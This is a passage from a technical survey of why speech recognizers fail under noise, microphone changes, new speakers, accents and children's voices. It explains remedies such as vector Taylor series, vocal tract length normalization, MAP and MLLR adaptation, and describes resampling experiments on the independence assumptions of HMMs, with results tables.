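Spectral subtraction estimates the noise energy in each band from a stretch without speech, and subtracts it from the energy of the noisy speech. This works if the noise stays steady and the system can tell where the speech begins. Errors in the estimate matter most in quiet bands. In the quiet band of the example above, the speech has an energy of exp(3), or about 20, and the noise has an energy of exp(5), or about 148. If the noise estimate is 10% too high, the subtraction leaves about 5 instead of 20, while in the loud band the same error changes the result by only about 0.2%. If the estimate is 20% too high, the result in the quiet band is negative, which is impossible for an energy, so the program has to substitute a small positive value. As bands switch between positive results and substituted values, brief tones appear and disappear, which engineers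 call musical noise.

Another approach leaves the sound alone and changes the recognizer's acoustic model. Parallel model combination starts with a hidden Markov model trained on clean speech and a statistical model of the noise:

1. Convert the means and variances of both models from cepstral features back to energies.
2. Add the noise's means and variances to those of the speech.
3. Convert the results back to cepstral features and use them for recognition.

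The addition is valid only if speech and noise are independent. The common version of the method also assumes the sum is log-normally distributed, which is only approximately true and gives unreliable variances when speech and noise are about equally loud.

Vector Taylor series replaces the curve in the distortion equation with a straight line that touches it at the average values of speech and noise. For one band, with the channel already included in the speech, the adapted mean and variance are

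mean = m_x + log(1 + exp(m_n − m_x))

variance = G² × v_x + (1 − G)² × v_n, where G = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(m_n − m_x))

Here m and v are the means and variances of the speech and the noise. If the example's values are the means, the loud band's mean barely moves from 9, while the quiet band's rises from 3 to 5.13. G is 0.98 in the loud band and 0.12 in the quiet one, so variation in the quiet band is mostly noise in the adapted model. Acero, Deng and colleagues reported in *HMM Adaptation Using Vector Taylor Series for Noisy Speech Recognition* that the method approximates the performance of a recognizer trained on the noisy speech.

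Both methods normally model the noise with a single average and variance, which suits steady noise from a fan or engine but not a slamming door or a conversation. A more detailed noise model can follow changing noise, but the recognizer then has to consider every combination of speech state and noise state. Droppo and Acero warn that changing noise can resemble a word in the vocabulary more closely than it resembles silence, so the recognizer may output words that nobody said.

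A third group of methods learns corrections from simultaneous clean and noisy recordings of the same speech. Acero and Stern, in *Towards Environment-Independent Spoken Language Systems*, developed corrections for desk-top microphones, one of which depended on the signal-to-noise ratio at each moment. *Signal Processing for Robust Speech Recognition* explains that learned corrections are easy to apply but usually need paired recordings from the new environment, while methods based on an equation need no pairs but work only if the equation describes that environment correctly.

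### Training on many noises

The table shows Droppo and Acero's average error rates on Aurora-2, from 0 to 20 dB.

| Remedy | Trained on clean speech (%) | Trained on noisy speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 9.9 |
| Mean normalization | 28.6 | 7.0 |
| Mean and variance normalization | 15.0 | 6.5 |
| Standard processing that includes spectral subtraction | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Vector Taylor series, applied to the acoustic model | 11.4 | – |
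| Vector Taylor series, applied to the features | 10.8 | 6.7 |

None of the remedies made the recognizer trained on clean speech as accurate as one trained on noisy speech. Vector Taylor series came close, but the version applied to the acoustic model estimated each noise from all the test recordings in the same condition. A recognizer in use would not have recordings sorted by noise. Combining noisy training, vector Taylor series and normalization gave the lowest error rate, 6.2%.

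Training on many noises requires developers to anticipate the conditions of use. Set B is only a mild test of wrong guesses, since a restaurant and a railway station are not very different from an exhibition hall and a subway. The method also broadens the acoustic model's distributions, so similar sounds overlap more. This probably explains why the noise-trained recognizer was slightly worse on clean digits. If developers know the exact conditions, training on those alone works better.

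Results on digits may not apply to larger vocabularies. Hirsch's *Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends* (2001) describes a similar test with WSJ sentences and a 5,000-word vocabulary. According to Droppo and Acero, some techniques that worked well on Aurora-2 failed on this task or needed too much computation.

### Why added noise is easier than real noise

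In most of these tests, people spoke in quiet surroundings and researchers later added noise from separate recordings, such as those in SPIB's *Noise data*, which include the babble of 100 people in a canteen at 88 decibels. In a room that loud, people raise their voices and pitch, lengthen their vowels and put more energy into higher frequencies, a reaction known as the Lombard effect. Added noise therefore changes only n in the equation, while real noise also changes x. A recognizer trained on calm speech with added noise has no examples of this way of speaking. The Lombard effect may not always increase errors, since a raised voice also stands out better from the noise, but its impact can't be measured with noise added later.

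Mixtures also usually leave out what happens in a real room, where speakers turn their heads and move away from the microphone, and their voices echo. Dietzen et al. caution that success on simulated data does not necessarily show how well a method will work in real conditions.

Droppo and Acero, however, found that methods which did well on Aurora-2 also tended to do well on Aurora-3, which was recorded in real cars, and concluded that simulated noise was adequate for evaluation. Their evidence supports using simulated noise to choose between methods, but it does not show that the error rates match those in real use. Car noise is also fairly steady, which suits most of the remedies. Fujimoto, Takeda and Nakamura (2006), in *CENSREC-3*, also recorded speech in moving cars, collecting Japanese words under 16 driving conditions with a close-talking and a hands-free microphone.

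Changes in the voice can still cause failures. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested current dictation systems on whispered speech. Four left out 26–32% of the words, although no system had an error rate above 2.5% on normal speech. Several others, including Google's Gemini, changed by less than one point, so current technology can handle whispering. Some words were lost before recognition began. When a speech detector selected the audio to pass to the Whisper recognizer, the error rate rose from 1.0% on normal speech to 42.9% on whispers, mostly because of missing words.

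### Neural recognizers in noise

Some neural recognizers now make fewer errors in noise than people do. Patman and Chodroff (2024) tested British listeners and two recognizers, Whisper large-v3 and wav2vec 2.0, on sentences with static-like noise or pub noise. AlphaGalileo's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* reports that Whisper beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where they were about equal. Wav2vec 2.0 did worse than the listeners. It had trained on 40 days of speech, compared with more than 500 years for Whisper. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish, while Whisper tended to fill gaps with fluent but wrong words.

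*Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. People understood 80% of key words when noise and speech were equally loud, while a neural recognizer had error rates above 80% in heavy noise and could not separate overlapping voices. The evidence about recognizers in general is weaker because the study had only nine volunteers, took some of its human results from earlier work and tested one recognizer.

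De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, asked 20 people to transcribe recordings with added noise at −2.5 to 10 dB, and ran several recognizers on the same recordings. They also passed the recordings through five noise-removal programs. The last column gives the lowest error rate each listener group or recognizer reached with any of these programs.

| | WER, clean (%) | WER, noisy (%) | WER, after noise removal (%) |
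|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 4.9 | 14.4 | 18.8 |
| QuartzNet | 5.4 | 41.8 | 27.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 3.9 | 29.8 | 18.9 |
| Parakeet | 3.0 | 5.0 | 10.2 |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 1.9 | 5.9 | 8.6 |

The recognizers differed little on clean speech, so a test without noise would not have shown which ones were accurate in noise. On noisy speech, Parakeet and Whisper, which were both trained on very large and varied collections of speech, made less than half as many errors as the human listeners. The listeners came from diverse backgrounds and heard sentences that were only loosely connected.

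Noise removal helped QuartzNet and wav2vec 2.0 but made Parakeet and Whisper worse. De Oliveira and colleagues think this is probably because the large training collections contained plenty of noisy speech but little speech distorted by noise-removal programs.

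## New speakers, accents and children

A recognizer can fail even in a quiet room with a familiar microphone because the speaker's voice differs from those in its training data. A speaker-dependent recognizer is trained on recordings of the one person who will use it, while a speaker-independent one is trained on many people so that anyone can use it. Bell (2025) notes in *Speaker Adaptation* that speaker-dependent systems can make far fewer errors than speaker-independent ones trained on the same amount of data. Adaptation is meant to reach that accuracy with a small fraction of the recordings.

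### One voice or many

In *A Study on Speaker-Adaptive Speech Recognition*, Huang compared a speaker-independent recognizer with recognizers tuned to individual speakers, using Resource Management, a corpus of read sentences about naval resources. The speaker-independent recognizer was trained on 3,990 sentences from about 100 people. Each of the four test speakers also had a recognizer tuned on 2,400 of their own sentences, and Huang tested one man's recognizer on the other three speakers. The table shows word error rates.

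| Test speaker | Speaker-independent (%) | Tuned to the test speaker (%) | Tuned to the first man (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second man | 4.8 | 2.7 | 8.5 |
| First woman | 3.1 | 1.0 | 62.1 |
| Second woman | 5.8 | 1.5 | 55.3 |

The speaker-independent recognizer had an average error rate of 4.3%, compared with 1.4% for recognizers tuned to the person speaking. Recognizers tuned with only 600 sentences per person still averaged 2.6%, but this result was not due to those sentences alone, because training started from the speaker-independent models.

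A speaker-independent model is less accurate because its distributions have to cover everyone's version of each sound. One person's vowel in "pen" may resemble another's in "pin", so the distributions for the two vowels overlap. A model of one person can keep them apart, but it fits other people badly. The first man's recognizer was almost perfect for him but nearly useless for the women. Training on about 100 voices removed most of that failure, though it caused a few more errors for him.

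### Warping the frequency scale

Much of the difference between men's and women's voices comes from the length of the vocal tract, the tube between the vocal cords and the lips. Its resonant frequencies, called formants, are inversely proportional to its length. Lee and Rose (1998) report in *A Frequency Warping Approach to Speaker Normalization* that the length ranges from about 13 cm in adult women to over 18 cm in adult men, and that formants can differ by up to 25% between speakers.

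Suppose a speaker with a 17 cm vocal tract pronounces a vowel with formants at 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz. If a speaker with a 15 cm tract holds the same mouth shape, each formant is 17 ÷ 15 times as high, at about 567, 1,700 and 2,833 Hz. The energy moves into different frequency bands, so the recognizer's features change even though the vowel is the same. Multiplying the second speaker's frequencies by 0.88 brings the formants within a few hertz of the first speaker's.

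Vocal tract length normalization applies such a factor to each speaker. Lee and Rose did not try to measure the tract. They chose the factor that made the speech most probable under the recognizer's own model:

1. Recognize the utterance without any warping, to get a provisional word sequence.
2. Recompute the features with each of 13 factors, evenly spaced from 0.88 to 1.12.
3. Keep the factor for which the model gives the features the highest probability, assuming the provisional words are right.
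4. Recognize the utterance again with that factor.

The program moves and widens or narrows the frequency bands in which it measures energy, so it does not need to alter the recording. Lee and Rose also warped the training speech. They alternated between choosing a warping factor for each speaker and retraining the model, so that the model contained less variation in vocal tract length.

Warping reduced errors by about 20% on strings of digits spoken over the telephone, although each test utterance lasted only 0.5 to 4 seconds. Separate models for men and women reduced them by 15%, and cepstral mean normalization by 10%. The average warping factor was 1.00 for men and 0.94 for women, which fits the physical explanation. Because the factor is a single number, it can be estimated from very little speech, but it can correct only differences that stretch or compress the whole spectrum.

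In Ellis's test on the TIMIT corpus, a recognizer trained on men's voices misrecognized 57.9% of women's speech sounds, and normalization reduced this to 48.5%. Some of the remaining errors are ones the recognizer would make on any speaker.

### MAP: averaging old and new means

In most recognizers of the period, each state of the hidden Markov model described its features with several Gaussians, or bell-shaped distributions. The most direct way to adapt to a new speaker is to move the mean of each Gaussian towards that speaker's data. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) adaptation does this while giving the old mean a fixed weight:

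new mean = (τ × old mean + sum of the new values) ÷ (τ + n)

Here n is the number of frames of new speech that belong to the Gaussian, and τ is the number of frames that the old mean counts for. The program can also divide a frame among several Gaussians according to their probabilities. The formula resembles count merging for language models, which is also a form of MAP estimation.

Suppose the old mean of one feature is 5, the new speaker's average is 6 and τ is 10. After two frames, the new mean is (10 × 5 + 2 × 6) ÷ 12, or about 5.17. After 10 frames it is 5.5, and after 90 it is 5.9. If the new speech contains no frames for this Gaussian, the mean stays at 5. Gauvain and Lee, in *Bayesian Learning of Gaussian Mixture Densities for Hidden Markov Models*, explain that a large τ leaves the old values almost unchanged, while a small τ makes adaptation very fast. Fast adaptation is risky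 if the first few frames are unusual. Bell describes values of τ up to about 20 as typical.

In *MAP Estimation of Continuous Density HMM*, Gauvain and Lee compared MAP with training a recognizer from scratch on the new speaker's recordings. They measured the word error rate for 12 speakers on Resource Management.

| Speech from the new speaker | Trained from scratch (%) | MAP, from a general model (%) | MAP, from a model for the speaker's sex (%) |
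|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.9 | 11.5 |
| 2 minutes | 31.5 | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| 5 minutes | 12.1 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| 30 minutes | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

With two minutes of speech, starting from the old means prevented most of the errors made by the recognizer trained from scratch. With 30 minutes, n was much larger than τ for most sounds, so the starting point hardly mattered, as the formula predicts.

Adapting the general model with two minutes of speech reduced errors by 51% for women but only 22% for men. A year earlier, Gauvain and Lee had trained their general model on speech from 78 men and 31 women. If the later model used similar data, it probably fitted women's speech less well before adaptation, leaving more errors to correct.

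### MLLR: moving thousands of means together

MAP needs examples of nearly every sound because it adapts each Gaussian separately. Maximum likelihood linear regression (MLLR) instead learns one rule for moving many Gaussians at once:

new mean = A × old mean + b

A is a square matrix and b is a list of offsets. The program chooses the values of A and b that make the new speaker's recordings as probable as possible.

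An invented example with a single feature shows how this helps. Three sounds have means of 2, 4 and 7, and the new speaker has so far said only the first two, with averages of 2.6 and 5.0. The rule with A = 1.2 and b = 0.2 fits both averages. It also moves the third mean from 7 to 8.6, whereas MAP would leave it at 7 until the speaker said that sound.

Leggetter and Woodland (1995), in *Maximum likelihood linear regression for speaker adaptation*, used a recognizer with 1,778 states and six Gaussians per state, or 10,668 Gaussians. Each Gaussian's mean has 39 numbers, so adapting every mean separately would require estimating 416,052 numbers. A single transform shared by all the Gaussians, which multiplies each mean by a matrix A and adds a vector b, requires only 1,560, with 39 × 39 = 1,521 in A and 39 in b.

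They found an improvement after three sentences, or about 11 seconds of speech, which is 1,100 frames at 100 frames per second. If each frame belonged to one Gaussian, at least nine in ten Gaussians would have no data, and MAP could not adjust them. But 1,100 frames contain 42,900 numbers, enough to estimate 1,560 parameters.

With more speech, the program can group similar Gaussians into classes and estimate a separate rule for each class. The table gives Leggetter and Woodland's word error rates, again on Resource Management with 12 speakers.

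| Sentences from the new speaker | Number of rules | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 15 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 15 | 2.7 |
| 600, used to retrain the whole model | – | 1.8 |

A single rule stopped improving after about 15 sentences. With 40 sentences, or roughly two and a half minutes of speech, using 15 rules instead of one reduced errors by a fifth. Using a full matrix for each rule also helped. A simpler version that adjusts each of the 39 features separately had an error rate of 3.2%, even with 300 rules, which have as many parameters in total as 15 full ones.

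MLLR supports part of what advocates of statistical methods had promised. It could tune a recognizer to a new speaker from a few sentences, without an expert studying the voice or the speaker reading a special text. The same kind of calculation can also correct for a new microphone or room, because it does not depend on what caused the difference.

### Why MAP overtakes MLLR

Nagesha and Gillick, in *Studies in Transformation-Based Adaptation*, compared MAP with a close relative of MLLR on read *Wall Street Journal* sentences. The second method used 30 rules, each for a group of similar sounds. They ran each method once with correct transcripts of the adaptation speech and once with a recognizer's transcripts, which had a word error rate of about 21.5%. Without adaptation, the error rate on the test sentences was 16.2%.

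| Adaptation speech (minutes) | Shared rules, correct transcripts (%) | MAP, correct transcripts (%) | Shared rules, automatic transcripts (%) | MAP, automatic transcripts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 12.9 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 15.1 |
| 13 | 12.2 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| 67 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 12.6 | 11.9 |
| 78 | 11.9 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 12.0 |

With correct transcripts, MAP matched the shared rules with 13 minutes of speech and was clearly better by 67. The shared rules gained almost nothing from the extra hour. A speaker with a lisp, for example, may pronounce "s" unusually but "f" normally. A rule shared by both sounds has to compromise between them, and more speech only makes the estimate of that compromise more precise. MAP can adjust "s" without changing "f" once it has enough examples of each.

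Increasing the number of rules from 30 to 100 did not ease this limit in Nagesha and Gillick's tests, even with 78 minutes of speech. With 6.5 minutes, it raised the error rate to 18.3%, worse than no adaptation. More rules should eventually remove the limit, since MLLR with one rule per Gaussian would amount to estimating every mean afresh. In the tests, applying the shared rules first and MAP afterwards gave an error rate of 11.5% at 13 minutes with correct transcripts, lower than either method alone.

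Frequency warping remained useful alongside the other methods. In a slightly different version of the recognizer, it reduced the error rate from 15.3% to 13.4% before adaptation and from 12.0% to 11.4% after 78 minutes of adaptation. The smaller gain after adaptation suggests that the shared rules had already corrected most of the effect of vocal tract length.

Speaker-adaptive training applies the same idea to the original training data. In *Experiments in Speaker Normalisation and Adaptation for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Pye and Woodland describe how the program estimates the Gaussians together with a set of MLLR rules for each training speaker. The rules account for the differences between speakers, so the Gaussians can be narrower. Nagesha and Gillick's version lowered the error rate obtained with 39 minutes of adaptation speech from 12.0% to 10.8%.

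*Speaker Adaptation Techniques for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Shinoda, 2011) surveys eigenvoices alongside MAP and MLLR. Eigenvoices need even less speech from a new speaker. The program finds the few main ways in which the training speakers' models differ, and describes a new speaker as a weighted combination of them. It only has to estimate the weights, but it can't represent a voice that differs from the training speakers in some other way.

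### Foreign accents

An accent can replace one sound with another. A German speaker of English may say "sink" for "think", so adapting the model of "th" to that speaker would make it overlap with the model of "s". Warping the spectrum doesn't help, because the speaker's vocal tract doesn't cause the substitution.

Wang, Schultz and Waibel, in *Comparison of Acoustic Model Adaptation Techniques on Non-Native Speech*, recorded Germans arranging appointments in English. Their recognizer, trained on 34 hours of native speakers doing the same, had a word error rate of 16.2% on native speech and 49.3% on the Germans'. The higher error rate was not due to the Germans' choice of words, which the language model predicted better than the native speakers' (a perplexity of 211, compared with 323), probably because the Germans kept to familiar words and phrases.

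The researchers then had 52 minutes of accented speech from 64 people to improve the acoustic model.

| Acoustic model | WER on German-accented English (%) |
|---|---|
| Native English | 49.3 |
| Native English and native German | 48.7 |
| Accented English only | 43.5 |
| Native and accented English pooled | 42.7 |
| Native English, adapted by MAP | 37.5 |
| Weighted average of native and accented models | 36.0 |
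| Native English, with adapted sound contexts and MAP | 35.5 |

Recognizers model a sound differently depending on the sounds around it, and a decision tree learned from native speech determines which contexts share a model. In the best method, Wang and colleagues also let the tree grow new branches where the accented speech differed.

Even so, adaptation closed only about 14 of the 33 points between accented and native speech. Less than an hour of accented speech worked better than 34 hours of native speech, which is clear evidence of domain shift. The remaining 19 points could come from too little training data or from accented speech being more varied and harder in itself, because so little data can't show how accurate a fully matched recognizer would be. Adaptation worked better when the same number of minutes came from more people. The researchers also left the pronunciation dictionary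 unchanged, so the recognizer still relied on native pronunciations.

MLLR showed a similar limit with Spanish-accented English, where it tended to help least on sounds that Spanish lacks. Speakers replace or vary these sounds in ways that a rule shared with other sounds cannot capture.

Native regional accents can also change individual vowels and consonants. Developers can include these accents in the training data from the start. The digit corpus that Lee and Rose used, for example, was collected in shopping malls in 15 dialect regions of the United States. Training on many accents helps speakers from those regions, but it broadens the distributions in the same way as mixing men and women.

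### Children

In *Robust recognition of children's speech*, Potamianos and Narayanan tested recognizers trained on adults and found word error rates two to five times as high for children as for adults. The younger the children were, the higher the error rate. *Deep-neural network approaches for speech recognition with heterogeneous groups of speakers* cites eight studies from 1996 to 2009 that found a steep loss of accuracy, especially for younger children.

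Vocal tract length again explains part of the problem. Children have short vocal tracts, and a young child's formants can lie well above the range of adult voices. A telephone line removes some of this information. *A comparison of human and computer recognition accuracy for children's speech* (D'Arcy and Russell, 2005) reports from earlier work that a reduced frequency range harms the recognition of children more than that of adults, and this loss of information may be the reason.

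Potamianos, Narayanan and Lee (1997), in *Automatic speech recognition for children*, combined frequency warping with an adjustment to the overall shape of the spectrum, and improved recognition of children's speech by 25–45%. Separate models for different ages reduced errors by a further 10%. If a child's error rate starts at four times an adult's, removing 45% of the errors and then 10% of the rest would still leave it at about twice the adult rate.

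The usual next step is to train on speech from children of the same age as the users, which should remove the mismatch. For digits spoken over the telephone, representative training data was enough for speakers aged 15 to about 70. Outside that range, error rates rose dramatically even when the training data was balanced across age groups. Domain shift therefore cannot fully explain the difficulty with children or the oldest speakers.

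Part of the remaining difficulty comes from how children speak. In *Improving speech recognition for children using acoustic adaptation and pronunciation modeling*, Shivakumar, Potamianos and colleagues (2014) point out that children are still learning vocabulary, pronunciation and grammar as their vocal tracts grow. Speaker adaptation improved recognition in all the age groups they tested, and modeling children's pronunciations also showed promise. Warping the spectrum isn't enough for a child who says "wabbit", because the recognizer needs a different dictionary entry for that pronunciation.

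### Adapting to the recognizer's own mistakes

Supervised adaptation uses a correct transcript, obtained for example by having the speaker read a known text. In daily use there is usually no transcript, so the system has to use the recognizer's own output instead. If that output is wrong, adaptation can make the same error more likely, as a cache does in a language model.

Suppose that one feature separates "pin", with a mean of 3, from "pen", with a mean of 5, and that the two distributions are equally wide. The boundary is at 4. A new speaker says "pin" with an average value of 4.2, so the recognizer usually outputs "pen". After 10 such frames, with τ at 10, MAP has two possible results:

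| Transcript | New mean for "pin" | New mean for "pen" | New boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ("pin") | 3.6 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Recognizer's output ("pen") | 3.0 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

With the correct transcript, the speaker's average "pin" is now on the right side of the boundary. With the automatic transcript, it is further on the wrong side, and the recognizer now also misrecognizes a clearer "pin" at 3.9, which it would have recognized correctly before.

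In Nagesha and Gillick's experiment, adapting with automatic transcripts instead of correct ones raised the error rate by about 1.5 points for MAP and 0.7 for the shared rules. A shared rule is less vulnerable because correctly recognized sounds outweigh some of the errors. For Leggetter and Woodland's recognizer, which started with an error rate of only 4.3%, the increase from using automatic transcripts instead of correct ones was at most 0.2 points. In both experiments, unsupervised adaptation still did better on average than no adaptation.

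Averages over speakers can hide harm to some of them. When a German speaker of English has a word error rate of 49%, unsupervised adaptation relies on a transcript that is about half wrong. The errors follow the speaker's accent, so they are likely to recur and push the model's means in the same wrong direction. The results reported for these experiments do not show whether speakers with the highest initial error rates gained less or even lost accuracy, but this mechanism suggests that unsupervised adaptation is least reliable for these speakers, who need it most.

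Zeppenfeld, Finke and colleagues, in *Recognition of Conversational Telephone Speech Using the Janus Speech Engine*, tried to keep recognition errors out of adaptation on Switchboard. They ran the recognizer several times with different language model weights and counted how often each word reappeared. Words that kept changing were more likely to be wrong, so they excluded those words from MLLR. Adaptation with this filter reduced the word error rate from 43.4% to 40.8%. They credited the filter with a 1.4-point improvement over unfiltered adaptation, though correct transcripts would have helped much more.

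The filter correctly judged whether a word was right or wrong for only about 70% of words. An accent can also make the recognizer produce the same wrong word every time, which the filter would accept as reliable. Asking the speaker to read a few known sentences avoids this problem, and Leggetter and Woodland's result with 11 seconds of speech suggests that the speaker need not read much.

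## Simulations and interviews on why recognizers were brittle

Adaptation recovered some of the accuracy lost to a new voice or microphone, but it did not explain why recognizers were so sensitive to such changes. Possible causes included the false assumptions that the hidden Markov model (HMM) makes about speech and the features that recognizers computed from the sound. To find out which mattered most, a few researchers made artificial speech that fit the model's assumptions, then restored the properties of real speech one at a time.

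### Speech that fits the model

An HMM treats each frame of speech as independent of all the others once its state is known:

P(frames | states) = P(x₁ | s₁) × P(x₂ | s₂) × P(x₃ | s₃) × …

It also assumes that the frames of each state follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of several. Researchers had always known that both assumptions were false, but they had not known how many errors each caused.

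A program can generate speech that satisfies the recognizer's modeling assumptions. It looks up the pronunciation of each word, turns the sounds into a sequence of states, and draws random frames from each state's distribution. If a recognizer does well on this speech and badly on real speech, the extra errors must come from differences between real speech and the model.

*Studies in Acoustic Training and Language Modeling Using Simulated Speech Data* (McAllaster and Gillick, 1999) describes such a test on Switchboard's telephone conversations. The recognizer had a word error rate (WER) of 48.8% on real speech and 10.8% on speech simulated from dictionary pronunciations. On speech simulated from the pronunciations linguists had heard in the conversations, the WER was 43.9%. The frames were independent in both simulations, so independence cannot explain the difference. McAllaster and Gillick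 blamed most of the recognizer's errors on varied pronunciation. In 72 minutes of conversation, speakers had pronounced "that" in 117 ways, while the dictionary listed two.

The simulation may exaggerate the problem. The acoustic model had already learned many reduced sounds under their dictionary labels, so combining its distributions according to the linguists' transcripts could produce speech unlike any real speaker's. Better pronunciation models also lowered WER on Switchboard by only about two points.

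### Drawing real frames from urns

Wegmann and Gillick's small *Wall Street Journal* recognizer, which had a WER of 18% on real speech, had a WER of only 0.2% on simulated speech. To find out which of the two assumptions mattered, Wegmann and Gillick needed frames that were independent but did not follow a Gaussian. They borrowed an idea from the bootstrap, a statistical method that draws repeatedly from a real sample instead of assuming a formula for the population:

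1. Use the recognizer and the correct transcript to assign every frame of real speech to a state.
2. Put all the frames assigned to the same state into one "urn".
3. Take the state sequence of a test sentence and, for each position, draw a frame at random from that state's urn, then put it back.
4. Run the recognizer on the new sequence of frames.

Each frame in the new sentence is real, but its neighbours may come from other sentences and speakers, and only the state sequence connects them.

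The WER on this resampled speech was 0.5%, even though the frames were far from Gaussian. One measure of their spread had a median of 54.9 across the states, but would have been 19.5 if the Gaussian assumption were true. Assuming the wrong distribution therefore did little harm by itself, and Wegmann and Gillick concluded that dependence between frames was a major source of errors.

### Why similar frames mislead a recognizer

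Suppose a speaker's vowel is slightly unusual, so that its first frame favours the wrong word by 2 to 1. The next nine frames sound almost the same and favour the wrong word by the same ratio. The HMM multiplies the ten ratios as if they were independent evidence, which puts the wrong word ahead by 1,024 to 1. If the ten frames were instead drawn independently from an urn, most would probably favour the right word and outweigh the unusual one.

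This overcounting helps explain why recognizers raise the language model's probability to a power. On real *Wall Street Journal* speech, Wegmann and Gillick normally used a power of 16, which keeps the exaggerated acoustic evidence from outweighing the language model. On simulated speech, the right power was 1, and using 16 raised the WER from 0.2% to 2.0%.

Discriminative training, which adjusts the acoustic model to favour the correct transcript over its rivals, reduced the WER on real speech from 18% to 12%. Wegmann, Gillick and Gillick (2012), in *Discriminative training for speech recognition is compensating for statistical dependence*, attribute the method's success to compensating for the model's false independence assumption, which it leaves unchanged.

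Wegmann and Gillick also mixed real and resampled frames. They divided each sentence into runs of frames with the same state, and the runs averaged 3.4 frames.

| First frame of each run | Other frames | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 17.7 |
| Real | From urns | 5.7 |
| From urns | From urns | 0.6 |

In the second row, fewer than a third of the frames were in their original places, yet the WER was more than nine times as high as in the third row. Frames must therefore depend on each other across states as well as within them. Part of this dependence comes from the features, which include rates of change calculated from neighbouring frames. But the contrast remained when the researchers left out these rates, with a WER of 30% on real speech and 1.4% on resampled speech.

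One could object that the model itself assigned the frames to states. Wegmann and Gillick replied that any division of the speech into runs would do, since the frames turned out to be dependent and the model assumes they are independent. This reply is convincing on whether dependence exists, but less convincing on how many errors it causes. The model assigns frames partly by how well they fit each state, which may make the urns more distinct than the sounds are.

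The fall from 18% to 0.5% also does not mean that modeling dependence would remove nearly all the errors. More Gaussians and other refinements brought the WER on real speech below 6%, even though the larger recognizer still treated frames as independent. Wegmann and Gillick believed that dependence caused most of the remaining errors.

### Near and distant microphones

In *Don't multiply lightly*, Gillick, Gillick and Wegmann (2011) started with fully simulated speech and replaced simulated components, such as the time spent in each state, with real ones, one at a time. The independence assumption seemed to do far more harm than the others. The report on a National Science Foundation grant for this research, reproduced by Grantome, concluded that recognizers would make "virtually no errors" if speech satisfied both assumptions.

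These tests used matched training and test speech. Parthasarathi, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *The Blame Game in Meeting Room ASR*, tried the method under domain shift, using meetings recorded through close and distant microphones at the same time. They trained one acoustic model on about 20 hours of speech from the close microphones and another on the same speech from a distant microphone.

They also filled urns with longer pieces of speech, which could be all the consecutive frames of one state, a whole speech sound (a phone) or a whole word. Frames within a piece keep the dependence they had in real speech, but separate pieces are independent of each other. The table gives WER as the test speech becomes more realistic.

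| Test speech | Near model, near speech (%) | Distant model, distant speech (%) | Near model, distant speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1.4 | 1.8 | 43.0 |
| Single frames from urns | 1.9 | 3.4 | 59.9 |
| Whole states | 9.6 | 23.2 | 75.8 |
| Whole phones | 21.4 | 45.5 | 80.6 |
| Whole words | 37.6 | 63.5 | 80.6 |
| Real speech | 44.7 | 71.4 | 84.7 |

In both matched conditions, nearly all the errors appear after the single-frame row, as dependence returns. The largest proportional increase comes with whole states, when the WER for near speech rises fivefold, but the step from phones to words adds more percentage points (16 compared with 8).

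A whole word also restores one speaker's voice, speed and pronunciation. "Dependence" in this experiment therefore includes the varied pronunciations that McAllaster and Gillick blamed, so the two explanations partly overlap.

In the mismatched condition, by contrast, the near model already had a WER of 43.0% on simulated distant speech, even though every frame was independent and Gaussian. The distant model had a WER of only 1.8% on simulated distant speech, so the sounds could still be told apart through the distant microphone. Noise and echo had changed their features to values that were typical of other sounds in the near model. Parthasarathi and colleagues call this change in a sound's features from one microphone to another a lack of invariance.

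Steven Wegmann, who worked on all these experiments, had expected the independence assumption alone to explain the brittleness. He described his surprise in a 2013 talk recorded by SuperLectures. The distant recordings sounded only a little different to him and were perfectly intelligible.

### How much the mismatch cost

Parthasarathi and colleagues concluded that under mismatch the features caused about as many errors as the model did. About half of the final 84.7% error rate does appear in the simulated row. But of the other 42 points, 17 appear in the single-frame row, before any dependence returns, so they must come mainly from the wrong shape of the distributions, which had added almost no errors in matched conditions. Only the remaining 25 points come from dependence.

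The split also depends on the order in which the researchers restored the properties of real speech. On simulated distant speech, using the near model instead of the distant one adds 41 points to the word error rate. On real distant speech it adds only 13, from 71.4% to 84.7%, because the distant model already gets most of the words wrong, which leaves fewer new errors for the near model to make. The second figure would matter more to a developer, because it implies that about two-thirds of the 40-point rise from 44.7% to 84.7% would have remained after retraining for the distant microphone.

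Parthasarathi and colleagues then tried to correct the mismatch with MLLR, which moves Gaussians in groups. Using the recognizer's own output as the transcript, it reduced the WER on simulated distant speech from 43.0% to 15.4%. This removed about two-thirds of the excess over simulated near speech. The rest probably remained because the change of microphone affects the features in ways too complicated for a few linear rules to describe. The researchers reported this result only for simulated speech, so it does not show how much MLLR would help in a real meeting.

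The experiment used unusually simple acoustic models with one Gaussian per state, which is partly why the WER was so high even with near microphones. Wegmann said in the talk that the pattern was the same with mixtures of about eight Gaussians, and that discriminative training did not fix the mismatch.

The test set was also small, with 58 minutes of speech from 18 people. Repeating each resampling test five times changed the results very little, but this measures only the random variation in draws from the urns, and other speakers might have given different results. The researchers had discarded about 30% of the utterances because they could not reliably align the two recordings, and had removed every test utterance with a word that the language model lacked. Real meetings would therefore have caused further errors that the table leaves out.

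The simulated distant speech is also only as realistic as the distant model that generated it. For example, an echo carries sound from one frame into the next, which independent frames cannot reproduce. The 43.0% therefore measures the effect of a simplified change of microphone.

### Objections from other researchers

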